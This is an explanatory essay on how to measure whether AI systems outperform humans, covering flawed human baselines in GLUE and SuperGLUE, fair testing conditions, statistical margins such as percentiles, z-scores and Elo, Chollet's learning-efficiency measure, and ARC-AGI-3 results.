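Some of the best-known claims of superhuman performance come from language-understanding tests, which show how little a published human score can mean. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, and to 23rd on its predecessor, GLUE. Declerck and colleagues looked into where the human scores came from. The table gives the best score on each task among the five leading systems at the time.

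| Task | People | Best system | Share of items people answered | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 3% | $23.75 |
| CB (whether a text supports a statement) | 95.8 | 98.6 | 40% | $23.75 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 100.0 | 99.4 | 20% | $23.75 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | 81.8 | 89.6 | 100% | Not given |
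| ReCoRD (reading with common-sense knowledge) | 91.7 | 96.4 | 100% | $3.60 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 17% | $17.00 |
| WiC (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 21% | Not given |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100% | $23.75 |
| AX-g (pronouns and gender) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 28% | $23.75 |
| AX-b (a broad diagnostic set) | 76.6 | 72.9 | 9% | $23.75 |

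The systems outscored humans on six of the ten tasks. One system, VEGA v2, outscored humans on all six, but it scored −0.4 on AX-b, about what guessing would give.

"Human performance" also meant different things on different tasks. On most, it was a majority vote, usually of five people, so systems were compared with a group rather than an individual. On WiC, it was the average of individual scores. A vote might have put the human score, which was 80, well above the best system's 77.7. In SQuAD 1.1, a separate reading test, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human prediction and marked it against the other workers' answers. A worker who selected a slightly longer phrase than the rest could lose the mark despite having understood the passage.

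Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some of the human scores. The best systems beat humans by the most on MultiRC (7.8 points), where the pay is unknown, and ReCoRD (4.7 points), where it was $3.60 an hour. On the six tasks where the pay was $23.75 an hour, the systems never led by more than 3.4 points and were behind on three. This pattern fits the suspicion, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap was due to pay.

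The faulty answer keys also put people at a disadvantage. One MultiRC question asks what affects the motion of an object, and the key accepts "mass of the object" but rejects "the object's mass". A careful reader will lose a mark, whereas a system trained on similar data may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the key. To check WiC, the researchers asked 25 people at a Danish conference to judge six of its word pairs, and the majority disagreed with the key on three. The key gives "fall" the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered thought the meanings were different. With only six pairs, all hand-picked, this check can't be used to estimate the error rate of the entire test.

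GLUE provides better evidence. In a 2019 study cited by Declerck and colleagues, Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five human annotators agreed. This shifted the gap between people and systems in people's favour by more than three points on average. On some tasks the systems did worse on these clearer items than on the full test, which suggests that they had picked up quirks of the data.

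Some choices worked in people's favor. On the six best-paid tasks, workers took the real test only if they scored at or above the median during training, and voting removed many careless slips. Declerck and colleagues therefore conclude that the scores could neither establish superhuman performance nor rule it out. Their findings concern the tests and systems of 2023, not current models. They also recommend publishing each person's answers, so that readers of any such test can work out the average, the best individual score and the majority vote, and see which of them the machine beat.

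### Protocols for measuring people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a more careful procedure. They work at Google DeepMind and want to compare AI systems with people on ten cognitive abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The procedure has three stages:

1. The tester gives the system a broad set of tasks for each ability. The tasks are private, vary in difficulty and format, and have been checked by an independent party.
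2. A large sample of people takes the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and external tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education.
3. For each ability, the tester calculates what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The result is a profile that may put one system above 95% of people at reasoning and below half of them at social cognition.

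The highest standard Burnell and colleagues discuss in detail is the 99th percentile on all ten abilities. They note that requiring the system to match the best person in the sample would be somewhat stronger, but that it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is. One exceptional participant can raise the maximum by many points and leave the 99th percentile of a large sample almost unchanged. A diagnostic test that uses the best of fifty physicians as its baseline has this weakness. Burnell and colleagues also warn that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, so even a score above the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny.

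They illustrate the procedure with invented systems, and many of the tests it needs did not exist when they published it. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes to develop tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps.

The representative sample of adults suits its original purpose but not a claim of narrow superintelligence. Few people in it can read a brain scan or prove a theorem, so a system could outperform 99% of them and still be worse than most specialists. For a single domain, the tester should keep the matched conditions but recruit practitioners.

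Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In a review of language-model benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) counts 146 papers that give one and 305 that don't. Official guidance on baselines is brief. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, recommends validated, statistically robust human baselines where an evaluation compares AI with the alternatives. It does not cover the design of new evaluations.

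The most specific requirements come from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report who the human participants were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how the developer got them to do their best, and how their test differed from the machine's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. Because these rules only cover disclosure, a badly designed baseline can satisfy all of them, but a reader would be able to see what was wrong with it.

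### A checklist for equal conditions

A test score can understate what someone is able to do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a person or machine does in a test, and competence, the underlying ability. If people take a test under worse conditions than a machine, a gap in performance may not reflect any gap in competence.

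Equal conditions are not right for every claim. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. People now drive with automatic safety aids, so anyone deciding whether to replace them should compare the car with drivers who have those aids. A claim about replacing current practice calls for people who work as they normally do. For a claim that a machine is more able than people, the tester should match five conditions:

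1. **Items.** Both sides answer every item, with the same instructions and examples, and the same rule decides the score. If the human participants have time for only 100 of 3,000 questions, the tester should also report the machine's score on those 100. Where judges do the marking, they shouldn't know which answers came from the machine.

2. **Time.** The informatics olympiad gives contestants five hours a day for three problems, while the AI system in the prompt-style study had a single response per run. It is hard to say which side this favours. Equal time on the clock isn't obviously fair either, because a developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once. *TasteVal* limits both the hours and the computing power available for experiments. Another option is to match costs. If an expert gets five hours at $100 an hour, the machine gets $500 worth of computation. Whatever the limit,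 the report should give the time and computation that each side actually used.

3. **Tools.** Burnell and colleagues want participants to have the same tools that the system is expected to use. They add that a tool can change what a test measures, since a system that looks up historical events on the internet is no longer showing what it remembers. AI assistance for the human side needs an explicit rule. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI model to write code as the systems had, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, which were the skills under test.

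4. **Incentives and preparation.** Paying for correct answers seems to help people slightly. When *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies of people answering mathematics questions with and without a chatbot, the one with such payments had the higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons. Promising a reward to a model does nothing comparable. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tried it on 23 models, and their average accuracy was 68.1% without the promise and 68.6% with it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Developers improve a model's results by refining its instructions, and the human equivalent is practice and study. *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before they began.

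5. **Attempts.** Suppose a machine has an even chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, while a person has a 70% chance. With one attempt each, the person wins. If the machine gets four independent attempts and the tester counts the best, it solves 94% of the problems and appears far superior. Given four attempts under the same rule, the person would solve 99%. Both sides should have the same number of attempts, and the tester should decide beforehand whether the first, the average or the best one counts. Failed attempts have to stay in the average.

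## Setting the margin and testing whether it is met

Once the tester has a fair human score, the criterion still needs a margin by which the system must exceed it and a rule for deciding whether a result meets that margin. The margin can be a share of people beaten, a distance in human standard deviations, or a winning record in direct play.

### Beating a share of the experts

Morris and colleagues define most of their "Levels of AGI" by percentiles, such as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Nobody can test every skilled adult, so the tester gives a random sample of them the same test as the system.

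If a system outscores every expert in a sample, the sample must include at least 29 experts to show with 95% confidence that the system is better than at least 90% of the profession. A system better than exactly 90% would have a 90% chance of outscoring any one expert and a 0.9^29, or 4.7%, chance of outscoring all 29. With 28 experts, the chance would be 5.2%. A system below the 90th percentile would therefore pass the 29-expert test less than one time in twenty. For any other share p of the profession, the tester needs the smallest n for which p^n is no more than 0.05.

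| Claim: better than at least | Experts needed with no losses | Experts needed with one loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of experts | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Requiring the system to beat every expert is harsh, because even a system that is better than 99% of experts has a one in four chance of losing to at least one in a sample of 29. If the tester recruits 46 experts and allows one loss, that system passes 92% of the time, and a pass still supports the claim that a system is above the 90th percentile at 95% confidence. But the tester has to choose the rule beforehand, because starting with 29 experts, seeing one loss and then recruiting another 17 gives the system two chances to pass.

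ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* gives procedures for setting a limit that covers a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. One method assumes only that the distribution of scores is continuous, which rules out ties. With this method, the highest score among 29 randomly chosen experts is a limit that covers at least 90% of the profession with about 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a system that outscores all fifty physicians in a diagnostic test has shown only that it is better than about 94% of physicians. This holds only if the fifty are a random sample, which is hard to arrange when the best physicians are too busy to take tests.

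The numbers in the table keep growing as the share approaches 100%. If exactly one practitioner in a population of a million is better than the system, a random sample has to include 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including that person. If the claim covers an unlimited population, such as everyone who might ever take up the profession, no finite random sample can support "better than all humans".

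Chess avoids this problem because ratings identify the person most likely to beat the program, so the tester only needs to arrange a match with that person. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that an AI system has beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2, whereas a program that sorts texts by sentiment must be judged against human labels that may be wrong. The paper's method gives a confidence score for the claim that such a program outperforms the average human annotator. Some programs passed this test in 2021, but beating the average annotator is a much weaker achievement than beating a champion.

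### Distance from the human average

Percentiles don't measure distance. A system that outscores the best person by one question is at the same percentile as one that outscores that person by fifty. The usual unit of distance is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. A system's z-score is its lead over the human average in these units:

z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

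Suppose the fifty physicians average 54% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the best of them scores 72%. That physician is 2.25 standard deviations above the average, about what one would expect of the best of fifty. A system that scores 82% is 3.5 standard deviations above the physicians' average.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use z-scores to describe how uneven a system's abilities are. They illustrate the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

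- On AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.20, so its z-score was +1.99.
- On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, so its z-score was −1.02.

These figures show how much a z-score depends on the human data behind it. They are out of date as measures of what AI can do, since the newer Gemini 3 Pro scores +2.29 and +0.47 in the same paper.

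AIME contestants have qualified for a difficult mathematics contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures come from workers recruited online, so a z-score of +2 against one group can't be compared with +2 against the other. A z-score also depends on the spread within the group. If physicians who all follow one protocol have a standard deviation of 2 points, a lead of 6 points over their average is three standard deviations. Among the more varied physicians above, the same lead is less than one standard deviation.

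The ARC-AGI-1 standard deviation also appears to measure the wrong thing. It comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), in which about ten people attempted each of 400 puzzles. LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each puzzle and then averaged those shares, so the 22.8 points seem to describe how much the puzzles differ in difficulty rather than how much people differ in ability. In the same study, 33.8% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none, so individual scores must have a standard deviation of at least 33 points. Using 33 points would change the z-score from −1.02 to about −0.7. This figure still partly reflects luck, which has a large effect on individual scores because most participants were given only five puzzles.

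The margin also depends on how many attempts people are allowed. They averaged 64.2% with three attempts per puzzle and 47.8% with one. A model that scored 41% would be only 0.3 standard deviations below the one-attempt average.

Morris and colleagues convert a z-score of +1.99 into roughly the top 3% of human contestants by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This assumption is least reliable at the extremes, where claims of superintelligence are made. For example, a normal distribution with the AIME average and spread would put about 0.6% of contestants above the maximum score of 15. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, a z-score of +1.99 guarantees only that the system scores above about 80% of contestants. A tester who wants to claim a percentile should therefore count how many people the system outscores instead of inferring the percentile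 from a z-score.

Morris and colleagues also cap z-scores, for example at 3, so that one very large lead doesn't dominate their index. This is sensible for measuring unevenness, but a claim of superintelligence requires the uncapped figure, because a cap of 3 gives the same score to a system three standard deviations above people and one thirty above.

### Winning records

In games, the margin can be a difference in Elo ratings. If a program's rating is D points higher than its opponent's, the Elo formula gives its expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

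expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. Over 100 games, the program should score about 91 points, whether from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten.

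A match result supports a smaller rating lead than the score implies. If there are no draws and the games are independent, a program needs 32 straight wins to support a 400-point lead at 95% confidence, because a program with that lead has about a 0.91 chance of winning each game, and 0.91^32 is just under 0.05. Even a 6–0 result in Deep Blue's match against Kasparov would have supported a lead of only about 75 points. A perfect score over 100 games supports a lead of about 600 points, but it can't distinguish a lead of 800 from one of 1,200, since a program with either lead will often win every game.

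The formula works for any pairwise comparison. If judges choose between a lawyer's letter and a machine's, a 400-point lead means they choose the machine's ten times out of eleven. But the formula assumes that one number can describe each competitor's strength. This assumption can fail, since amateurs can beat a program that beats KataGo, so the tester should still include direct comparisons with the best humans.

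### A detectable lead and a large one

A lead in a test may be due to luck in which tasks were chosen, so testers often divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the average lead would vary if they repeated the test with new tasks. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, builds a definition of superintelligence partly on this ratio. The preprint's title refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. It sorts tasks into families and compares the system with a group of human experts on each family:

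standardised margin = average lead / standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests counting a standardised margin of about 2 as superhuman. A coverage measure gives the share of families in which the system reaches this threshold.

This ratio tests whether a lead is detectable, not whether it is large. Suppose a system leads the experts by an average of one point out of 100, and the differences across tasks have a standard deviation of 10. On 100 tasks the standard error is 10/√100, or 1, so the standardised margin is 1 and the system fails. On 400 tasks the standard error is 0.5, so the margin is 2 and the system passes. On 10,000 tasks the same one-point lead would give a margin of 10, which looks overwhelming.

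A large lead can also fail the test. Chojecki requires at least five tasks per family. If a system leads by an average of 30 points on five tasks and the differences have a standard deviation of 40, its standardised margin is only 1.7. With so few tasks, the threshold should be even higher, about 2.8, because five differences are too few to estimate their spread well. A company can therefore try to pass by adding tasks instead of improving its system.

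If each medical specialty is a family, a coverage requirement prevents a system from making up for poor results in neurology with a large lead in dermatology. High coverage is also hard to reach by luck, since a system exactly as good as the experts has about a 2% chance of passing any one family. But the system's lead may be trivial in every family that counts towards coverage.

The coverage rule is also ambiguous. Chojecki requires coverage of at least 95%, but the same condition requires every family to pass, which would make coverage 100%. Chojecki acknowledges this in a remark, yet treats 95% as enough in a later proof. Suppose there are twenty independent families and the system's true lead in each is three standard errors, which gives it an 84% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all twenty is 3%, compared with 15% for passing at least nineteen. The preprint includes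 no tests of real systems, so it provides no evidence about which rule works better.

Small tests also tend to overstate the lead of the systems that pass them. In the one-point example with 100 tasks, the system passes only if luck raises its measured lead to 2 points or more. This happens about 16% of the time, and the measured lead in those cases averages 2.5 points, two and a half times the true figure. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found a pattern consistent with this in 117 comparisons from 41 papers that used human judges to evaluate language systems. Comparisons with larger samples tended to report smaller improvements, although the correlation was slight.

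### Requiring a minimum lead with confidence

A criterion for superintelligence needs a minimum lead and a required level of confidence. The simplest way to combine them is to subtract two standard errors from the measured lead and require the result to be at least the minimum. If the minimum is 10 points, the system with a one-point lead will almost certainly fail, whether it is tested on 400 tasks, 10,000 or more.

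This rule makes the earlier diagnostic criterion, a score ten points above the best physician's on 200 patients, much harder to meet. Suppose that for a quarter of the patients, either the system or the physician gets the diagnosis right and the other gets it wrong. The standard error of the lead is then about 3.5 points, so if the physician scores 72% and the system 82%, the result supports a lead of only about 3 points. To support a ten-point lead, the system has to score 89%. With 2,000 patients, a little over 84% is enough.

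The true lead also has to exceed the 10-point minimum by a reasonable amount. A system whose true lead is exactly 10 points will almost always fail, however many patients there are. If the true lead is 15 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 50, the tester needs about 800 patients for an 80% chance of a pass. Showing only that the system is ahead takes about 90. The tester needs roughly nine times as many patients to show that the lead exceeds the minimum because the difference to detect is 5 points instead of 15, and the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

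This arithmetic does not determine what the minimum should be. Two ways of setting it are easier to defend than picking a round number. One is to use differences among people as the scale. If the best physician leads the average one by 18 points, the criterion could require the system to lead the best physician by another 18. The other is to choose a lead large enough to change practice, such as one that would prevent a given number of deaths.

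The standard error above reflects only the choice of patients, not the choice of physicians or the system's inconsistency. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, so a tester can run it several times on each case and report the variation. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report a measure of statistical uncertainty with the human baseline, and to justify any comparison between different kinds of summary, such as the best human's score and the machine's average.

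A baseline set by the best of fifty people is too high if some of that person's success was luck. Suppose fifty physicians each have a 60% chance of diagnosing each of 200 patients correctly, independently of one another. The top score will be about 68%, although every physician's true accuracy is 60%. To correct for this, the tester can use one set of patients to find the best physician and a fresh set to compare that physician with the system.

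The number of cases needed to test for rare, dangerous errors depends on whether the criterion is a fixed limit or a comparison. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes between comparing two models' rates of harmful answers and putting a limit on one model's rate. When a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that another model has half that rate. Putting a limit on one model's rate takes far fewer prompts. If the model gives no harmful answers to 299 prompts, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, by the same calculation as for the 99th percentile of experts. A diagnostic criterion could therefore set a fixed limit on missed emergencies, which would take fewer cases to test than a requirement that the system miss fewer than physicians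 do. The limit would apply to patients who actually have an emergency, so 299 patients of all kinds wouldn't be enough.

### When the test leaves no room for the margin

Before choosing a margin, the tester should calculate the margin that a perfect score would produce. A perfect score has a z-score of +2.50 on AIME 2025 and, with the published standard deviation, +1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so no system could meet a margin of three standard deviations on either test. Pairwise comparisons have a similar limit. If judges pick the worse answer 10% of the time, even a system whose answers are always better wins only 90% of comparisons, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 380 points.

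Sometimes the problem is the choice of scale. Chojecki notes that a five-point gain means something different at 90% than at 50%, and measures progress by the remaining shortfall or by the odds of success. He applies these scales to an overall index of ability, but they also work for a single test. The table compares three ways of setting a target.

| Best human score | Ten points higher | A quarter of the errors | Ten times the odds of success |
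|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 87.5% | 90.9% |
| 72% | 82% | 93% | 96.3% |
| 94% | Impossible | 98.5% | 99.4% |

Multiplying the odds by ten is equivalent to a 400-point lead in Elo. Targets set this way always fall below 100%, but they don't make the test any more informative. A system that scores 98.5% on 200 cases has made three errors, and its true error rate could be nearly 4%. A system that is always right would also miss the target if 2% of the answer key were wrong. Testing a target this close to 100% takes thousands of cases and an almost perfect answer key.

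Harder tasks are usually the better remedy, provided the tester chooses them fairly. If the tester keeps only the cases that the physicians in the comparison got wrong, those physicians automatically score zero. One group of physicians should identify the hard cases, and another should provide the baseline.

A tester can also measure something other than accuracy. In Go, the tester can measure how many extra stones a human needs for an even chance against the program, even if the program wins every game played without a handicap. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed alongside accuracy, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. If a system matches the best physician's 94% in a hundredth of the time, the tester can claim superhuman speed at that level of accuracy, but not superhuman accuracy.

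Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform, however hard the test is. A program cannot outperform people who already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the criterion for such a task should require optimal play instead of a margin.

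## Transfer and speed of learning as criteria

A system can beat the best human by the required margin after practising on far more cases than a person could see in a lifetime. Some researchers hold that this result shows skill but not intelligence, because it does not account for how much practice and built-in knowledge the skill required. They would rather judge a system by how quickly it learns something new or how well it applies what it learned on one task to another.

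### How a developer can buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from our assumption that high skill in a person is evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and whatever helped them learn chess will help them learn other things. This inference fails for machines, because a developer can "buy" skill for them in two ways.

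Developers can raise a program's skill in one domain without improving its ability in others in two ways. One is to write the knowledge into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did. The other is to supply more training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a good response to every situation in its training data. In a new situation, it reuses the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else.

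Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, the system that beat top players at Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

Chollet accepts a task score as the right measure when all anyone wants from the system is a task specified in advance, but he objects to treating the score as evidence of intelligence. Other researchers have adopted this view, for example in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022). A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition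 of intelligence.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, taking three quantities into account:

- **Priors** are the relevant knowledge that the system has before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that it receives during training. Repetition counts if the system still needs it, but not if the system has already absorbed the material.
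- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of a good solution that the system still has to supply, given what it started with and the simplest program that handles the training cases.

For a single task, the measure is roughly:

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over all tasks in the range. Somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, as with an ordinary benchmark.

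The three quantities are defined using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. If the shortest good chess program is 1,000 bits long, and the untrained system already contains enough information that only 400 more bits are needed, its priors are 0.6. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so a tester can only approximate these figures.

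To see how the measure separates two systems with equal scores, imagine that both learn to read a new type of medical scan. They start with the same knowledge and both reach 90%, but system A needs 200 labelled scans and system B needs 20,000. Suppose that priors are 0.2 and generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both, while experience is 0.6 for A and 3.8 for B. (Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information many times.)

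| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled scans | 200 | 20,000 |
| Final score | 90% | 90% |
| Priors + experience | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 3.8 = 4.0 |
| Chollet's measure | 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.09 |

System A is five times as intelligent on this measure. The true gap would probably be larger, because less of the test would be new to system B after 20,000 scans. A third system, whose designers had written the entire solution into it, would also score 90% on the test but almost zero on Chollet's measure, because it would have nothing left to work out.

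A hospital that only wants these scans read has no reason to prefer A. But if it buys a different scanner and both systems have to start again, A will be ready after four days and B after 400, at a rate of 50 labelled scans a day.

A tester can make this kind of comparison without calculating algorithmic complexity. Chollet recommends choosing tasks that both systems can learn, fixing the skill level they must reach, comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and counting the experience each one needs. Similar prior knowledge is the hardest condition to meet with language models, since their training text may contain thousands of articles about the scan in question. This is another reason to use tasks written after training ended.

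### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, also put learning first in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure SAI by adaptation speed, which is how quickly a system acquires new skills. They prefer this to a checklist of abilities because the list of possible tasks is endless.

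SAI requires breadth in what a system can learn, but not mastery of everything at once. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from specialists, and say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They give three main reasons:

- A system with finite energy and computing power can achieve more on one task if it doesn't have to spend them on others.
- Training on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the system worse at another.
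- The "No Free Lunch" theorem says that no learning method is better than any other when one averages over every possible problem.

The theorem is the weakest of these reasons. Chollet points out that it gives equal weight to every possible problem, while the problems we meet in our universe are a special selection. One method could therefore be better at nearly all the problems anyone cares about. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, which shows how good a specialist can be but not that a generalist with the same resources would do worse. They don't test this, and they grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

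In December 2025, before the paper appeared, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to their claim that human intelligence isn't general. He wrote in a post that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis claimed only that the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither ability. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, they argue, our limited time, memory and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

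Hassabis's claim was about what the brain could do without those limits, so this reply doesn't refute it. But the limits matter to anyone designing a test, because every test allows a finite amount of time and data.

SAI is harder to test than its simple metric suggests, mainly because Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which tasks have utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards but leave the choice to others. Learning to place advertisements might matter more than learning to diagnose a disease that affects 200 people if the standard is economic value, but a public vote might reverse the order. Until someone chooses a standard, a developer can dismiss any failure by saying that the task wasn't useful.

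The proposal also does not say whether speed is measured in time or in number of examples. One system might learn a task in two hours from a million examples, while another takes two weeks but needs only 500. The proposal does not specify how far the system must exceed humans or what it may know beforehand, either. Without a limit on prior knowledge, a system with undisclosed training on the task would appear to learn it instantly.

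### Three things called transfer

People use "transfer" in three senses, and each needs a different test. Strictly, it means using what a system learned on one task to do better on another. People also use the word when one algorithm learns several tasks separately, and when humans learn from a machine.

Suppose a system trained on chest X-rays also reads chest CT scans well. The tester can't attribute this to the X-rays, since other parts of the training may have covered CT. To measure transfer, the tester needs a second copy of the system, trained without the X-rays. The tester then trains both copies on the same 100 CT scans. If the copy trained on X-rays scores 85% and the other scores 70%, transfer added 15 percentage points. Training a second copy of a very large model costs too much for most testers, so they give the finished system a new task instead. This can show that the system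 handles the task, but not which part of its training helped.

AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn several tasks separately. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that it had surpassed leading programs at chess, shogi and Go, starting with only the rules and playing against itself. They trained a separate neural network for each game, so nothing the chess network learned helped the Go network. Chollet's framework treats the training algorithm as the "intelligent system" and each finished network as a "skill program", a fixed product that does one task.

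To test how well an algorithm transfers and how fast it learns, developers should have to finalize it before they know the new task, then report how much data, time and human engineering the task took. For a claim about chess alone, the new tasks could be variants with changed rules. The report needs all of these figures because an algorithm can learn quickly by one measure and slowly by another. AlphaZero trained at chess for only nine hours, far less time than people take to learn, but it played about 44 million games in that time. That is roughly 300 times the 146,000 games a person would play at ten a day for forty years.

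Knowledge can also pass from the machine to people. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that were new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on fresh positions. All four found AlphaZero's choices more often than before. This supports the idea that AlphaZero's network contained chess knowledge that even excellent players could learn. However, the group was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions.

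A stronger test would assign practitioners at random to study either the system's answers or those of human experts, for the same number of hours. Both groups would then work through new cases without help. If the first group did better, the system's answers would have taught them something the experts' answers did not. But failing this test wouldn't disprove superintelligence, because a system's methods might work very well and still be too complicated for people to follow.

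### ARC-AGI-3: learning without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which Chollet started in 2019, put his ideas into practice. The latest version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player must work out both by experimenting. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols to reduce the advantage of acquired knowledge. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

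The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and a system needs 100, the system scores 1% for that level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that needs twice as many actions as people scores only 25%. Later levels have more weight, so a system that completes only the first of five levels, at human efficiency, scores one fifteenth, or about 7%, for the game.

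The foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game for the first time. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

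This 100% is also not comparable to a system's score, which measures efficiency as well as completion. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Someone who completes every level but uses one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score 44%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four leading models in the foundation's table. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's "Fable-class" models about 20%, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

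In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results at six settings of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

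In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations to fit the context window. With the Standard harness, Astra probably had to repeat some of its reasoning. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (units of text that a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

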